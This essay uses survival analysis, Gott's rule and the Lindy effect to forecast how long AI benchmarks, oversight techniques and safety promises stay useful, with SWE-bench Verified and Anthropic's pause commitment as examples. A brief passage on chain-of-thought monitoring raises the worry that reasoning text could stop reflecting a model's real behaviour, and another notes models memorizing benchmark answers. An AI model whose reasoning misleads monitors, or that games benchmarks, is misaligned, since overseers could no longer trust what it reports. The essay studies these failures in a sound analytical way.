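# How long AI benchmarks, safety techniques and governance rules stay useful: forecasts from age and from hazard models

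## Lifespans, hazard rates and what it means to stop being useful

The tests, checks and promises that people use to keep track of AI tend not to last. A test that separated the best models two years ago may give them all nearly the same score today, a method for checking one generation of models may fail on the next, and a company may rewrite a safety promise when it becomes expensive. Some forecasting methods, such as Gott's rule, use only the age of a test, check or promise to estimate how much longer it will stay useful. Others come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, and fit a model to the lifespans of similar things in the past.

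Suppose a forecaster had asked three questions on January 1, 2026. Would SWE-bench Verified, a coding test then about sixteen months old, still separate the best models at the end of the year? Would the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they answer still be worth reading at the end of 2027? And would the AI company Anthropic still stand by its September 2023 promise to pause development if its safeguards were not ready? Two of the questions seemed settled within eight weeks. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified on February 23, and Anthropic dropped the pause promise the next day. The question about reasoning text is still open.

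SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare models. It contains 500 real bug reports and change requests from open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes tests hidden from the model. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how the scores spread from launch announcements into sales presentations and companies' adoption plans.

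Chain-of-thought monitoring, or reading a model's reasoning text, is an oversight technique, meaning a way for people or other systems to check what a model does, intends or can do. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a small example. The hidden tests for one task required a parameter that the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter had perhaps arrived around version 4.1 of the software, which let the researchers see that the model was drawing on something from its training. Monitoring works only while the reasoning text accurately reflects how the model reaches its answers. Anthropic (2025) noted in its safety report on Claude Opus 4.5 that it still refrains from training on the chain of thought. The worry is that such training would make the reasoning look better without changing the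 behaviour.

The pause promise was a voluntary commitment, a public safety promise that no law requires a company to make. It was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones.

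### Ending and ceasing to be useful

Benchmarks, oversight techniques and promises mostly don't fail at a definite moment, and they can stop doing their job long before anyone formally ends them. For people who rely on them, the important measure is useful life, the time from a thing's introduction until it no longer does the job it was made for.

It can be hard to date the end of a benchmark's usefulness. By OpenAI's account, scores on SWE-bench Verified lost their meaning before they stopped rising. The best score was 80.9%, still below the ceiling, when the company stopped reporting its results on the benchmark. It had audited 138 tasks that one of its models failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that rejected correct fixes because they lacked a detail the task didn't mention. OpenAI had also got models from three companies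 to reproduce original fixes or exact task details, which showed that all of them had seen some of the material in training.

The scores did keep rising. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the results page of a company that runs its own tests of models, lists top scores of 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2% as of September 1, 2026. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the top models score too close to the ceiling to be reliably told apart. OpenAI's audit percentage works out at 82 flawed tasks, which it described as extremely difficult or impossible to solve. But a score of 97.0% on 500 tasks leaves only 15 failures, so the leading model, Claude Opus 5, must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Newer models may be better at guessing unstated requirements, or they may have seen more of the answers. We can't tell which from the scores, so the climb from 80.9% to 97.0% on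 a benchmark its own maker had disowned is not a reliable measure of progress. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still lists the benchmark, with the label "Flawed".

The date when companies stop reporting a benchmark is also an unreliable guide to when it stopped being useful. Companies can keep reporting a benchmark for too long. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, with a footnote about evidence of memorization. Companies can also drop a benchmark while it is still useful. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no scores for two older tests, MMLU and MATH-500, and warns that a developer may leave out a benchmark because of cost or positioning.

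Whether a benchmark is still useful depends on what it is used for. The scores on Vals AI's last list run from 7.8% to 97.0%, so the benchmark still separates weak models from strong ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation by the top models alone. It does not use human performance as the end point, because models that have reached that level may still differ measurably from one another.

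OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the recommendation after an audit estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to July 8, which means the recommendation lasted four and a half months. The benchmark existed before the recommendation and still existed after the retraction, so a data set that mixed the lifespans of benchmarks with those of recommendations would be of little use.

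It is also hard to date the end of a promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, so the policy was still in force under its original name more than 33 months after the first version of September 19, 2023. By then Anthropic had dropped the policy's pause promise, which lasted 29 months. Yet one could argue for an earlier date. Williams and Freund explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and that the second version, of October 2024, widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones. Someone who thinks the policy's whole purpose was to make an unconditional promise would date the end to that second version, at 13 months. However, Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place when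 it dropped the promise, so the policy still serves part of its original purpose.

The date when an oversight technique stopped being useful may not be recorded. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer use those tests to argue strongly that a model's risks are low. It added that passing them is not strong evidence of high risk either. A model that failed the tests would still look reassuring, but few frontier models still fail them. Anthropic does not give the month when the tests stopped being strong evidence of low risk, so outsiders can record only that it happened by February 2026.

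| Thing | End point chosen | Measured lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, August 2024 | OpenAI stops reporting scores | 18 months |
| | Vals AI stops testing new models on it | at least 24 months |
| | Epoch AI stops listing it | not yet ended |
| Anthropic's pause promise, September 2023 | Wider exception for competitors' behaviour | 13 months |
| | Promise removed | 29 months |
| Anthropic's policy document, September 2023 | Document withdrawn | not ended at 33 months |

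The choice of end point alone can therefore more than double a measured lifespan. A forecast of how long something will last means little unless the forecaster specifies which event counts as the end.

### Survival functions, hazard rates and censored cases

Once the end point is defined, we can use survival analysis, which is an old and general method. Actuaries used it for mortality tables and engineers for machine parts, and Gwern's *'survival analysis' directory* lists studies of Roman emperors, Google products and teaspoons in an Australian research institute.

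Write T for a thing's useful life. The survival function S(t) is the probability that the thing is still useful at age t, that is, the probability that T is greater than t. It starts at 1 and can only fall. The hazard rate h(t) is the rate at which things of age t end, among those that have reached that age. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives the standard definition, h(t) = f(t)/S(t), where f(t) is the probability density of the lifespan. Each function determines the other:

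S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the area under the hazard curve from 0 to t.

A thing's median remaining life is the additional time it has an even chance of surviving. For a thing of age t, it is the m that solves S(t + m) = S(t)/2.

In an invented example of ten benchmarks, seven stopped being useful during the recorded period. The other three were still useful when the records ended, so we know only their minimum lifespans. Statisticians call these three cases censored.

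| Year of life | Useful at start | Ended during year | Hazard for the year | S at end of year | Censored at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 2/10 = 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.18 | 1 |

In the third row, five benchmarks entered their third year and two ended during it, so the hazard for that year is 0.40. The chance of lasting three years is the chance of lasting two (0.60) times the chance of getting through the third (also 0.60), or 0.36. This is a yearly version of the Kaplan–Meier method, the usual way to estimate a survival function from incomplete records. If endings fall evenly within each year, S reaches 0.50 at about 2.4 years, which is the median life of a new benchmark. For a benchmark that is already two years old, S has to fall from 0.60 to half of that, 0.30,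 which happens at about 3.3 years, so its median remaining life is 1.3 years.

Excluding the censored cases and using only the seven completed lifespans lowers the median for a new benchmark from 2.4 years to 1.75. Treating the censored cases as if they had ended on the day the records closed gives 2.0. Both shortcuts underestimate lifespans, and the error matters in a young field, where many of the cases have not yet ended.

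The method assumes that censored cases face the same hazard as other cases of the same age. That is reasonable if the records simply stop on some date. But Vals AI stopped running SWE-bench Verified because it was saturated, which is the event being studied, so it would be wrong to treat the benchmark as censored on that day. The hazard of 0.50 in the last row is also doubtful because it is based on only two benchmarks, one of which ended, and a different outcome for either one could have made it 0 or 1.

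### Constant, falling and rising hazard

With so few cases, a smooth curve with one or two adjustable numbers often works better than a table. The simplest is the exponential model, in which the hazard rate is a constant λ (lambda) and S(t) = exp(−λt). Median remaining life is then 0.693/λ at every age, a property Ord calls memoryless. If the hazard is constant and λ is known, knowing something's age does not help predict how much longer it will last.

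The Weibull model adds a shape parameter k:

S(t) = exp(−(t/b)^k) and h(t) = (k/b)(t/b)^(k−1)

Here b sets the time scale. The hazard falls with age when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. When k = 1, the formula reduces to the exponential model.

We can see how much the shape parameter k matters by comparing three populations that each have a median lifespan of three years and differ only in k.

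| Shape | Hazard | Median remaining life when new | At age two | At age four | Chance that a two-year-old ends within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | falling | 3.0 years | 7.9 years | 9.9 years | 12% |
| k = 1 | constant | 3.0 years | 3.0 years | 3.0 years | 21% |
| k = 2 | rising | 3.0 years | 1.6 years | 1.0 year | 32% |

In the bottom row, 73% of things reach age two and half as many, about 37%, reach 3.6 years, so something that has lasted two years has a median of 1.6 years left. Under the falling hazard, it would have nearly eight. The forecasts differ by a factor of five even though the age and typical lifespan are the same, so a forecaster also needs to know how the hazard changes with age.

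*On Ageing Properties of Lifetime Distributions* (Anakha and Chacko, 2021) sets out the terms reliability engineers use for the three shapes. "No ageing" means that remaining life does not depend on age, "positive ageing" means that it shrinks with age, and "negative ageing" means that it grows. The names are easy to get backwards, since positive ageing is the bad kind. The paper also describes a pattern that no single Weibull curve can match. Many devices have a high hazard at first, while manufacturing defects show up, then a low and steady one, then a rising one as parts wear out. A benchmark might follow the same pattern, with an early risk that someone finds broken tasks and a later risk that models master the sound ones.

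A group's hazard rate can fall even if none of its members gets stronger. If half of all safety promises were flimsy and half solid, each with its own constant hazard, the flimsy ones would mostly be broken first. The hazard rate among the remaining promises would then fall because a larger share of them would be solid.

A more basic doubt is whether age is the right predictor. SWE-bench Verified failed after eighteen months because models had trained on its source material and because its flawed tasks made up a growing share of what the best models still got wrong. Anthropic's quick biology tests stopped being useful when models knew enough biology. Age may be a decent stand-in for such causes while AI improves at a steady pace, but a poor one when the pace changes. For example, OpenAI reports that the pass rate of frontier models on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%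 in eight months. The open questions for benchmarks, oversight techniques and safety promises are therefore which shape of hazard fits each of them and whether age is the right variable to use.

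## Predicting how long something will last from its age alone

J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, thinks it is possible to forecast how long something will last without knowing what might end it or how its risk of ending changes with age. In May 1993 he published a rule in *Nature* for doing this from present age alone. He has applied it to governments, stage plays, the human spaceflight programme and the human species.

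Gott first used the idea on the Berlin Wall, as he recounts in *A grim reckoning* (1997). He visited the Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and wondered how long it would stand. He had no special knowledge of East–West relations, but he had not timed his visit to see the Wall go up or come down, so he treated it as a random moment in the Wall's existence. That gave him a 50% chance of being in the middle half of its life. If a quarter of its life was over, the Wall would last another 24 years, three times its current age. If three quarters was over, it would last another two years and eight months, a third of its current age. Gott told a friend there was a 50% chance that the end would fall between those limits. The Wall came down 20 years later.

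### From a random moment to a rule

Let t be a thing's present age, R its remaining life and T its total life, so that T = t + R. Gott assumes that people can observe the thing only between its beginning and its end, and that nothing is special about when they observe it. The fraction of its life already over, t/T, is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the chance that t/T is X or less is X.

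The rest is algebra. If t/T is at most X, then T is at least t/X, and R is at least (1/X − 1) times t. Writing Y for 1/X − 1 gives

P(R ≥ Yt) = 1/(1 + Y).

This is the Copernican estimate. The name comes from the Copernican principle, a long-standing working assumption in astronomy that our location in the universe is unlikely to be special. Gott applied it to moments in time. For the eight-year-old Wall, the rule gives these probabilities:

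| Multiple of present age | Further life of at least | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1/39 | 2.5 months | 97.5% |
| 1/3 | 2 years 8 months | 75% |
| 1 | 8 years | 50% |
| 3 | 24 years | 25% |
| 9 | 72 years | 10% |
| 39 | 312 years | 2.5% |

The 50% interval for remaining lifetime runs from 1/3 to 3 times present age, which corresponds to being between 25% and 75% of the way through the total lifetime. The 95% interval runs from 1/39 to 39 times present age, which corresponds to being between 2.5% and 97.5% of the way through. Gott used the 95% interval in most of his later work because scientists usually report results at that level.

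### The Bayesian version

The rule seems to produce a forecast from almost no information. In Bayesian statistics, a forecaster must start with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible lifespans assigned before seeing any evidence, and then update it. In 1994 a critic, P. Buch, pointed out which prior would reproduce Gott's numbers, and Gott adopted it.

The prior gives a total lifespan T a probability density proportional to 1/T. A lifespan between 1 and 10 years is then as likely as one between 10 and 100. If the moment of observation is random, the chance of finding the thing at age t is proportional to 1/T for every lifespan longer than t, and zero for shorter ones. Multiplying the two gives 1/T², which becomes t/T² once the probabilities add up to one. The area under that curve beyond (1 + Y)t is 1/(1 + Y), which is Gott's rule again. (The curve is a Pareto distribution.)

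An earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000), sets out the best argument for starting with a prior proportional to 1/T, which comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Suppose a forecaster knows so little that changing the unit of time would make no difference to the prior. If every lifespan T is multiplied by a constant α, the prior w must keep the same form, which requires w(αT) = w(T)/α. Only a density proportional to 1/T satisfies this for every α.

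Monton and Kierland (2006), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, illustrate such ignorance with a visitor who thinks a clock shows how many minutes a geyser has been erupting, then notices that the unit is years. If the visitor would keep the numbers in the forecast and change only the unit, the forecast passes Jaynes's test. Few people know this little about anything they care about. Monton and Kierland accept that the argument rarely applies exactly, because most forecasters would put some upper limit on a lifespan.

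### Gott's tests

On the day his paper appeared, May 27, 1993, Gott found 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows running in New York and phoned each theatre to ask how long its show had been open. Gott (2007) reports in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* that 40 had since closed, all within the 95% limits. *Marisol* had been open for 7 days and ran for 10 more, while *Cats* had been open for 3,885 days and ran for another 2,663. Ord adds that 42 of the shows had closed by 2016, all still within the limits.

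Gott also tested the rule on the 313 heads of state and government in power that day. By July 2003 the forecast had been right for 295, wrong for 17 and undecided for one. That is a success rate of 94.55% among the decided cases, assuming that nobody stays in office past the age of 100.

These are good results for a formula with one input, but the 95% intervals were very wide, with the top of each 1,521 times the bottom. Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, so his interval ran from 3 days to 4,953 days (about 13.5 years). For comparison, Gott used the terms of earlier presidents to calculate an interval of 72 to 4,295 days. Adding the election calendar, the two-term limit and past rates of death and resignation narrowed it to 226–2,796 days. Clinton left office after 2,795 days, so all three forecasts were right, but the last was far more informative.

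Gott compares his rule to an early X-ray telescope that can only place a source within a large patch of sky. A better telescope may narrow the patch without showing that the first was wrong. The comparison is fair, but anyone who had both telescopes would use the better one. Gott agrees that forecasts based on records of past cases may be more accurate, and he recommends his rule mainly where no such records exist.

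Sober (2003), in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, compares Gott's tests to judging a coin fair if 100 tosses give between 1% and 99% heads. A fair coin will pass, but so will most unfair ones. Sober would rather check the whole distribution. The Soviet Union was about 50 years old in 1969, so Gott's rule gave it a 1 in 40 chance of lasting more than another 1,950 years. Sober doubts that 1 in 40 repressive regimes of that age lasts so long. He offers this as a bet, without a count of regimes to support it, but a count seems very unlikely to prove him wrong.

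The musical *Cats* shows the same problem on a shorter time scale. Caves noted that it had run for 6,263 days by November 30, 1999, which under Gott's rule gave it a one-in-five chance of running for at least another 68.6 years. By Gott's figures, it closed 285 days later. One closure proves little, but a 20% chance of a musical running for nearly seven more decades was implausible even before the closing date was known, and the wide interval hid this.

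### Caves's objection

Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, accepts Gott's arithmetic but argues that Gott applies the result to a different question from the one it answers. His simplest statement of this objection is in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008).

In a large collection of similar things that began at random times and are still in progress today, those that will last exactly 30 years in total have present ages spread evenly between 0 and 30. A quarter of them are therefore in the first quarter of their lives, with at least three times their present age still to come. The same is true of those that will last 3 years or 300. So whatever the mix of lifespans, a share of 1/(1 + Y) of the whole collection has at least Y times its present age still to come. Gott's rule is right about this collection, but the 1/(1 + Y) probability applies to something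 picked from it by a person who doesn't know its age.

Now suppose the person learns that it is eight years old. The relevant cases are now the eight-year-old ones, and how many of them will last another eight years depends on how common long lifespans are. The correct formula uses the survival function S:

P(R ≥ Yt, given age t) = S((1 + Y)t) / S(t).

Learning the age t only rules out lifespans shorter than t. The randomness of the moment of observation no longer affects the forecast, so the forecaster again needs information about lifespans.

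Caves gives the extreme example of a timer that always runs for exactly 30 minutes. Someone who finds it ticking and cannot see the dial should treat it as equally likely to be at any point in the 30 minutes. Once they see that 20 minutes have passed, they know that 10 remain, but Gott's rule would still give a one-in-three chance that the timer will run for at least another 40.

Caves also finds a mistake in the Bayesian version. Long-lived things are more likely to be in progress when somebody comes across them, so a forecaster who assumes a random moment must weight each lifespan by its length, T. That weight cancels the 1/T factor from the random moment, leaving the original prior with lifespans shorter than the current age removed. Getting Gott's numbers therefore requires a prior over all lifespans proportional to 1/T² instead of 1/T.

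A prior of 1/T² amounts to a hazard rate of 1/t at age t, so something ten years old has a hazard of 10% a year and something twenty years old has 5%. Gott's rule therefore contains a specific hazard model. That model may suit some populations, but the Copernican principle gives no reason to expect it.

Caves concludes that Gott's rule is appropriate only when a forecaster can't identify any time scale for the thing in question. *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, so the rule gave it an even chance of publishing for another 123 years. Caves tried a constant hazard with an average life of 60 years, roughly a human lifetime, and got a 13% chance. A hazard that fell with age, but more slowly than Gott's, gave about 30%. Caves doesn't defend any of these figures, but they show how much the forecast changes when it takes into account that journals depend on people who retire and die.

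In 1996, the reporter James Glanz asked Gott when the Chicago White Sox, who had last won the World Series in 1917, would win it again. Gott predicted with 95% confidence that they would not win in the next two years but would win before 5077. The New York Times printed the prediction in 2000, and the team won in 2005. Caves calculated that Gott's rule gave a 0.10 probability of a win by that year. Giving the team a one-in-thirty chance each season, as one of about thirty clubs, would have made it 0.26. The win fits the second figure better, but a single result can't decide between them. More importantly, Gott's rule ignores the obvious fact that a team gets a new chance every year, which the 0.26 estimate takes into account.

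Caves then collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked out the six over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it would not, with odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott replied, "I don't do bets", and said that the rule applied to a random dog from the list.

All six dogs had died by 2008, so Caves would have won every bet. Gott also counts the dogs as a success for his rule. All 24 had outlived the lower limit of their 95% intervals, and only two puppies might outlive the upper one, so he expected the rule to be right for 92% to 100% of them. Both men were right, because they were answering different questions: Gott was forecasting for the whole list, and Caves for dogs whose ages he knew.

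### Geysers, and the demand for data

Even so, age seems to tell us something even when we know nothing else. The philosophers Monton and Kierland imagine a visitor to a park full of geysers who has no idea how long geysers erupt. Clocks beside two of them show that one has been erupting for 10 minutes and the other for 10 years. It would be no surprise if the first stopped within a few minutes, but it would be astonishing to arrive just as the second one stopped. So it seems reasonable to expect the older geyser to last longer, and they call this change in expectations a Gott-like shift.

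They reply to Caves that the extra weight for long lifespans is necessary if the prior describes every geyser that ever erupts, as he assumes. But a visitor's prior may instead describe only the geysers erupting now, and a 1/T prior for those already includes the weight. Gott replies similarly and adds that he uses this prior because he doesn't know the time scale, not because he believes there isn't one.

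The mathematics is no longer in dispute. Caves himself notes that a 1/T² prior over everything that ever exists is the same as a 1/T prior over the things now in progress. The remaining disagreement is about how often people know as little as the visitor. Caves seems to be right that they know more in most of Gott's examples.

A forecaster also cannot consistently apply Gott's rule to everything whose age is known. In *Against the Copernicans*, Brian Weatherson (2007) considers two plays that are still running, play A, which opened 20 weeks ago, and play B, which opened 10 weeks ago. Gott's rule gives B an even chance of running for another 10 weeks. But the plays have also been running together for 10 weeks, so the rule gives the same chance that both will still be running 10 weeks from now. These probabilities can both be right only if A is certain to run for as long as B does, which is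 absurd. Readers replied that nobody is wholly ignorant about the joint run, since it ends as soon as either play closes. That reply rescues the rule, but the forecaster must then decide which things it applies to. A safety policy that contains several promises raises the same difficulty, because the policy as a whole and each promise in it cannot all follow the rule independently.

Monton and Kierland give up much of Gott's original claim. They don't think his formula works for marriages, for example, because people know roughly how long marriages last. They do think that a couple married for many years will probably stay together longer than a couple married for a few weeks. They also accept that greater age can be evidence of less time left, since an older adult probably has fewer years left than a younger one. Whether greater age should raise or lower a forecast of the time left depends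 on the forecaster's prior. Their argument defends using age as evidence, but it gives no general support to the figure of 1/(1 + Y).

Sober goes further and rejects forecasts made without data, writing that if you have none, "you should go out and get some." He argues that whether an observer's moment can be treated as random is a factual question, which ignorance cannot settle. He cites the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who found that the chance of a family or genus going extinct did not depend on its age, whereas Gott's rule implies that older groups should last longer. Van Valen studied genera and families rather than single species, so his finding does not directly refute Gott's forecast for humanity, but it shows that a pattern Gott took as the default can fail.

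Monton and Kierland reply that data may be hard to obtain, and that people may need a forecast in the meantime. They add that Sober would have to be equally unsurprised whichever geyser stopped. They say only that this attitude would be difficult to maintain, not that it would be irrational. Their reply works for an unfamiliar geyser park but is weaker where somebody could compile a list of past cases in an afternoon.

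### Calibration and accuracy

Both sides can point to successes because a forecasting method can be right as often as it should be and still be of little use. A method is calibrated if the events it gives a 50% chance happen about half the time. It is accurate if its forecasts come close to what actually happens. (Scoring rules reward both.)

Ord shows that estimating remaining life as equal to present age is calibrated for any population, even humans, whose remaining life shrinks as they get older. If someone makes this estimate for every person in every year of their life, the estimates will be too low in the first half of each life and too high in the second. Half of all the estimates will then be too low and half too high, whatever the distribution of lifespans.

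Estimating that something will last as long again as it already has can be calibrated and still produce large errors. For a person who lives to exactly 80, the estimate at age 10 is 10 more years, when the true figure is 70. At age 70 it is 70 more years, when the true figure is 10. The average error over the whole life is 40 years. The true median remaining life, read from a survival curve, is also calibrated, and Ord points out that no other estimate has a smaller average error in years. The two estimates agree at every age only if the chance of surviving to age t is proportional to 1/t, which is the hazard pattern Caves found to be implicit in Gott's rule.

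A forecast interval can also be well calibrated across a population but fail at particular ages. Gott calculated from actuarial tables that the 95% interval would be right for 96% of all people alive in 1993, and more often for the middle-aged than for the very young and very old. For any single thing, the interval is wrong only during the first and last fortieth of its life. Anthropic's pause promise lasted 29 months, so the interval would have been wrong for roughly the first three weeks and the last three. On the promise's final day, Gott's rule would have given it an even chance of lasting another 29 months.

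### When people ask

Gott's argument also depends on why someone is observing at that moment. Gott tells readers not to use the rule at a friend's wedding, because guests are there to see the marriage begin. Monton and Kierland explain the problem with another example from the geyser park, in which a tour bus brings visitors to watch the first few minutes of an eruption. The visitors would have seen those minutes whether the eruption was going to last an hour or years, so its young age is no evidence of how long it will last. If the bus had happened to pass a geyser that had just started, the young age would have been evidence for a short eruption.

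The rule fails when the reason for asking is connected to how far through its life the thing is. A special occasion alone doesn't make it fail. In another of their examples, a ranger takes visitors to see the one moment when a geyser shoots purple liquid. The visitors have no idea whether this usually happens early or late, so they can treat the timing of their visit as random.

Gott's rule, which predicts how long something will last from its age alone, is usually unreliable for new products. In July 2007, when the iPhone had been on sale for about three weeks, the rule gave it an even chance of disappearing within another three. Weatherson wrote at the time that he would happily bet against that. When a reader objected that this was a special moment for the iPhone, he answered that if knowing that counts as special, people know something special about nearly everything. A newly launched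 benchmark is in the same position. People ask about its future because it has just come out, so a forecast based on its age in weeks will tend to be too pessimistic.

A threat creates the opposite error, a forecast that is too long. Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, imagines a member of a group that plans to blow up Stonehenge that night, with the explosives already in the truck. Stonehenge's age of nearly four thousand years would suggest excellent odds of surviving another year, but the plotter has good reason to expect its destruction that night. Similarly, people often ask how long a benchmark will last when scores approach the ceiling, or how long a safety promise will last when keeping it starts to look expensive. Gott's rule uses only age, so its forecasts keep getting longer even as the danger grows.

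On January 1, 2026, the rule would have given SWE-bench Verified, then about sixteen months old, roughly a 10% chance of losing OpenAI's support by February 23. It would have given Anthropic's pause promise, then 27 months old, about a 6% chance of ending by February 24. Both events happened. But these two cases are easy to remember because they ended, so using them to test the rule is unfair in the same way as picking the six oldest dogs. A fair test would fix a date in advance and include every benchmark or promise in use on that day, as Gott did with the theatres. Gott's intervals could pass such a test because they are calibrated across the whole list, but a developer deciding whether to rely on one benchmark probably knows much more about it than its age.

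## The Lindy effect: when a longer past means a longer future

Gott's rule implies a hazard that falls with age. The Copernican principle gives no reason to expect this, but some things may have a falling hazard anyway. A play that theatres have staged for four centuries seems more likely to be staged next season than one that opened last month. The Lindy effect is the tendency for remaining life to grow with age.

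The name comes from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians met to discuss show business. In 1964 Albert Goldman wrote in *The New Republic* that, according to their folklore, a comedian had only so much material, so the more often he appeared on television, the sooner his career would end. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot borrowed the name in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982) for nearly the opposite claim, that however much a person has produced so far, they will on average produce as much again. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, extended the idea in *Antifragile* (2012) to anything without a natural limit on its lifespan, such as a book or a technology. In his example, a book that has been in print for 40 years can expect another 40, and if it reaches 50, it can expect another 50.

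### Broad and narrow claims

The broad claim is only that remaining life grows with age. Ord points out that this is Taleb's official definition, and that the book example, in which remaining life equals current age, is a special case. The broad claim holds for any population whose hazard keeps falling with age. In the Weibull model with k = 0.5 and a median lifespan of three years, median remaining life is 15 years at age 12 and about 38 years at age 100. It keeps growing but shrinks as a share of age, so predicting that remaining life will equal current age gives too low a figure for about the first 17 years and too high a figure after that.

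The narrow claims give an exact number. In one version, mean remaining life always equals present age. In the other, median remaining life does, and this is the Lindy estimate. Eliazar (2017), in *Lindy’s Law*, connected such claims to the Pareto distribution, in which the survival function is a power of age:

S(t) = (t₀/t)^α for ages above some minimum t₀.

The hazard rate is then α/t. A larger exponent α means that long lifespans are rarer.

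The proof for the mean starts with mean remaining life at age t, which is the area under the survival curve beyond t divided by the curve's height, S(t). If this always equals p × t, the area beyond t equals p × t × S(t). Differentiating both sides and rearranging gives a hazard of (1 + 1/p)/t, and only a Pareto distribution with α = 1 + 1/p has that hazard. If mean remaining life equals age, p is 1 and α is 2.

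For the median, suppose that remaining life always equals q times age. Survival must then halve whenever age grows by a factor of 1 + q, which gives α = ln 2 / ln(1 + q). If median remaining life equals age, q is 1 and α is 1. (Strictly, the median condition also allows curves that wobble around the Pareto curve in a repeating pattern, but these are mathematical curiosities.)

The two exponents give very different forecasts for something that is ten years old:

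| | α = 2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate at age ten | 0.20 a year | 0.10 a year |
| Mean remaining life | 10 years | infinite |
| Median remaining life | 4.1 years | 10 years |
| Chance of lasting another 10 years | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of lasting another 90 years | 1% | 10% |

So the mean and median remaining lifetime cannot both equal present age. If the mean does, three quarters of ten-year-old things end before they reach twenty, and a few very long-lived ones raise the mean. If the median does, long-lived things are common enough to make the mean infinite. An infinite mean is possible, but Ord warns that it depends entirely on lifespans far longer than any in the data. The median is much less sensitive to them, which is a good reason to prefer it.

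People who cite the Lindy effect do not always say which version they mean. In *Notes to the Chapter on Prophecy*, Taleb (2011) uses the mean and an exponent of 2, which he calls reasonable but does not support with data. He adds that the growth in life expectancy matters more than the exact figure.

However, the exponent can greatly change the forecast. In *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) ask how long a signal from alien technology would probably last if astronomers detected one. They assume that signals last between one year and a billion years and that new ones have appeared at a steady rate over the galaxy's history. With an exponent of 2, a detected signal has a 95% chance of lasting less than 20 years in total. Putting an exponent of 1 into the same formula raises that limit to about 350 million years.

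### Why a hazard rate might fall

The most obvious explanation for the Lindy effect is that some things become stronger. An institution, for example, may learn from each crisis it survives. Taleb calls things that benefit from shocks antifragile, and he treats the Lindy effect as a sign of this robustness. But a mixture of fragile and robust things can also produce the effect, as with the flimsy and solid safety promises.

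Suppose half of a group has a constant hazard of 0.50 a year and the other half has a constant hazard of 0.05.

| Age | Fragile share of survivors | Hazard rate of the group | Median remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| 2 years | 29% | 0.18 | 7.3 years |
| 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 11.9 years |
| 10 years | 1% | 0.05 | 13.6 years |

A member that has survived ten years can expect almost four times as much further life as a new one, only because nearly all the fragile members have gone. Taleb relies partly on this explanation when he says that the technologies prone to ageing are already dead.

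Fossil data can help test the two explanations against each other. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, used a large catalogue of marine animals in which older genera survive extinction events more often than younger ones. They simulated a history in which every genus received a fixed toughness at its origin, and each extinction event removed the weakest genera until the number of extinctions matched the record. This model had no adjustable numbers, and it explained 25% of the variation in survival rates across 84 events. It overestimated the survival of old genera, so the researchers added some randomness to each event, which raised the figure to 64%.

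They then allowed toughness to grow or shrink as a genus aged. The fit hardly improved, and the best-fitting growth rate was close to zero. So sorting alone seems to account for most of the pattern in this data set. But the test covered only a steady trend shared by all genera, so some lineages may well have grown tougher.

### An unknown constant hazard

A forecaster can also get a Lindy effect for a single thing whose hazard is constant but unknown to them. The classic illustration is an urn that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described in 1814, which holds white and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws n balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and all n are white. The problem is to work out how likely the next ball is to be black.

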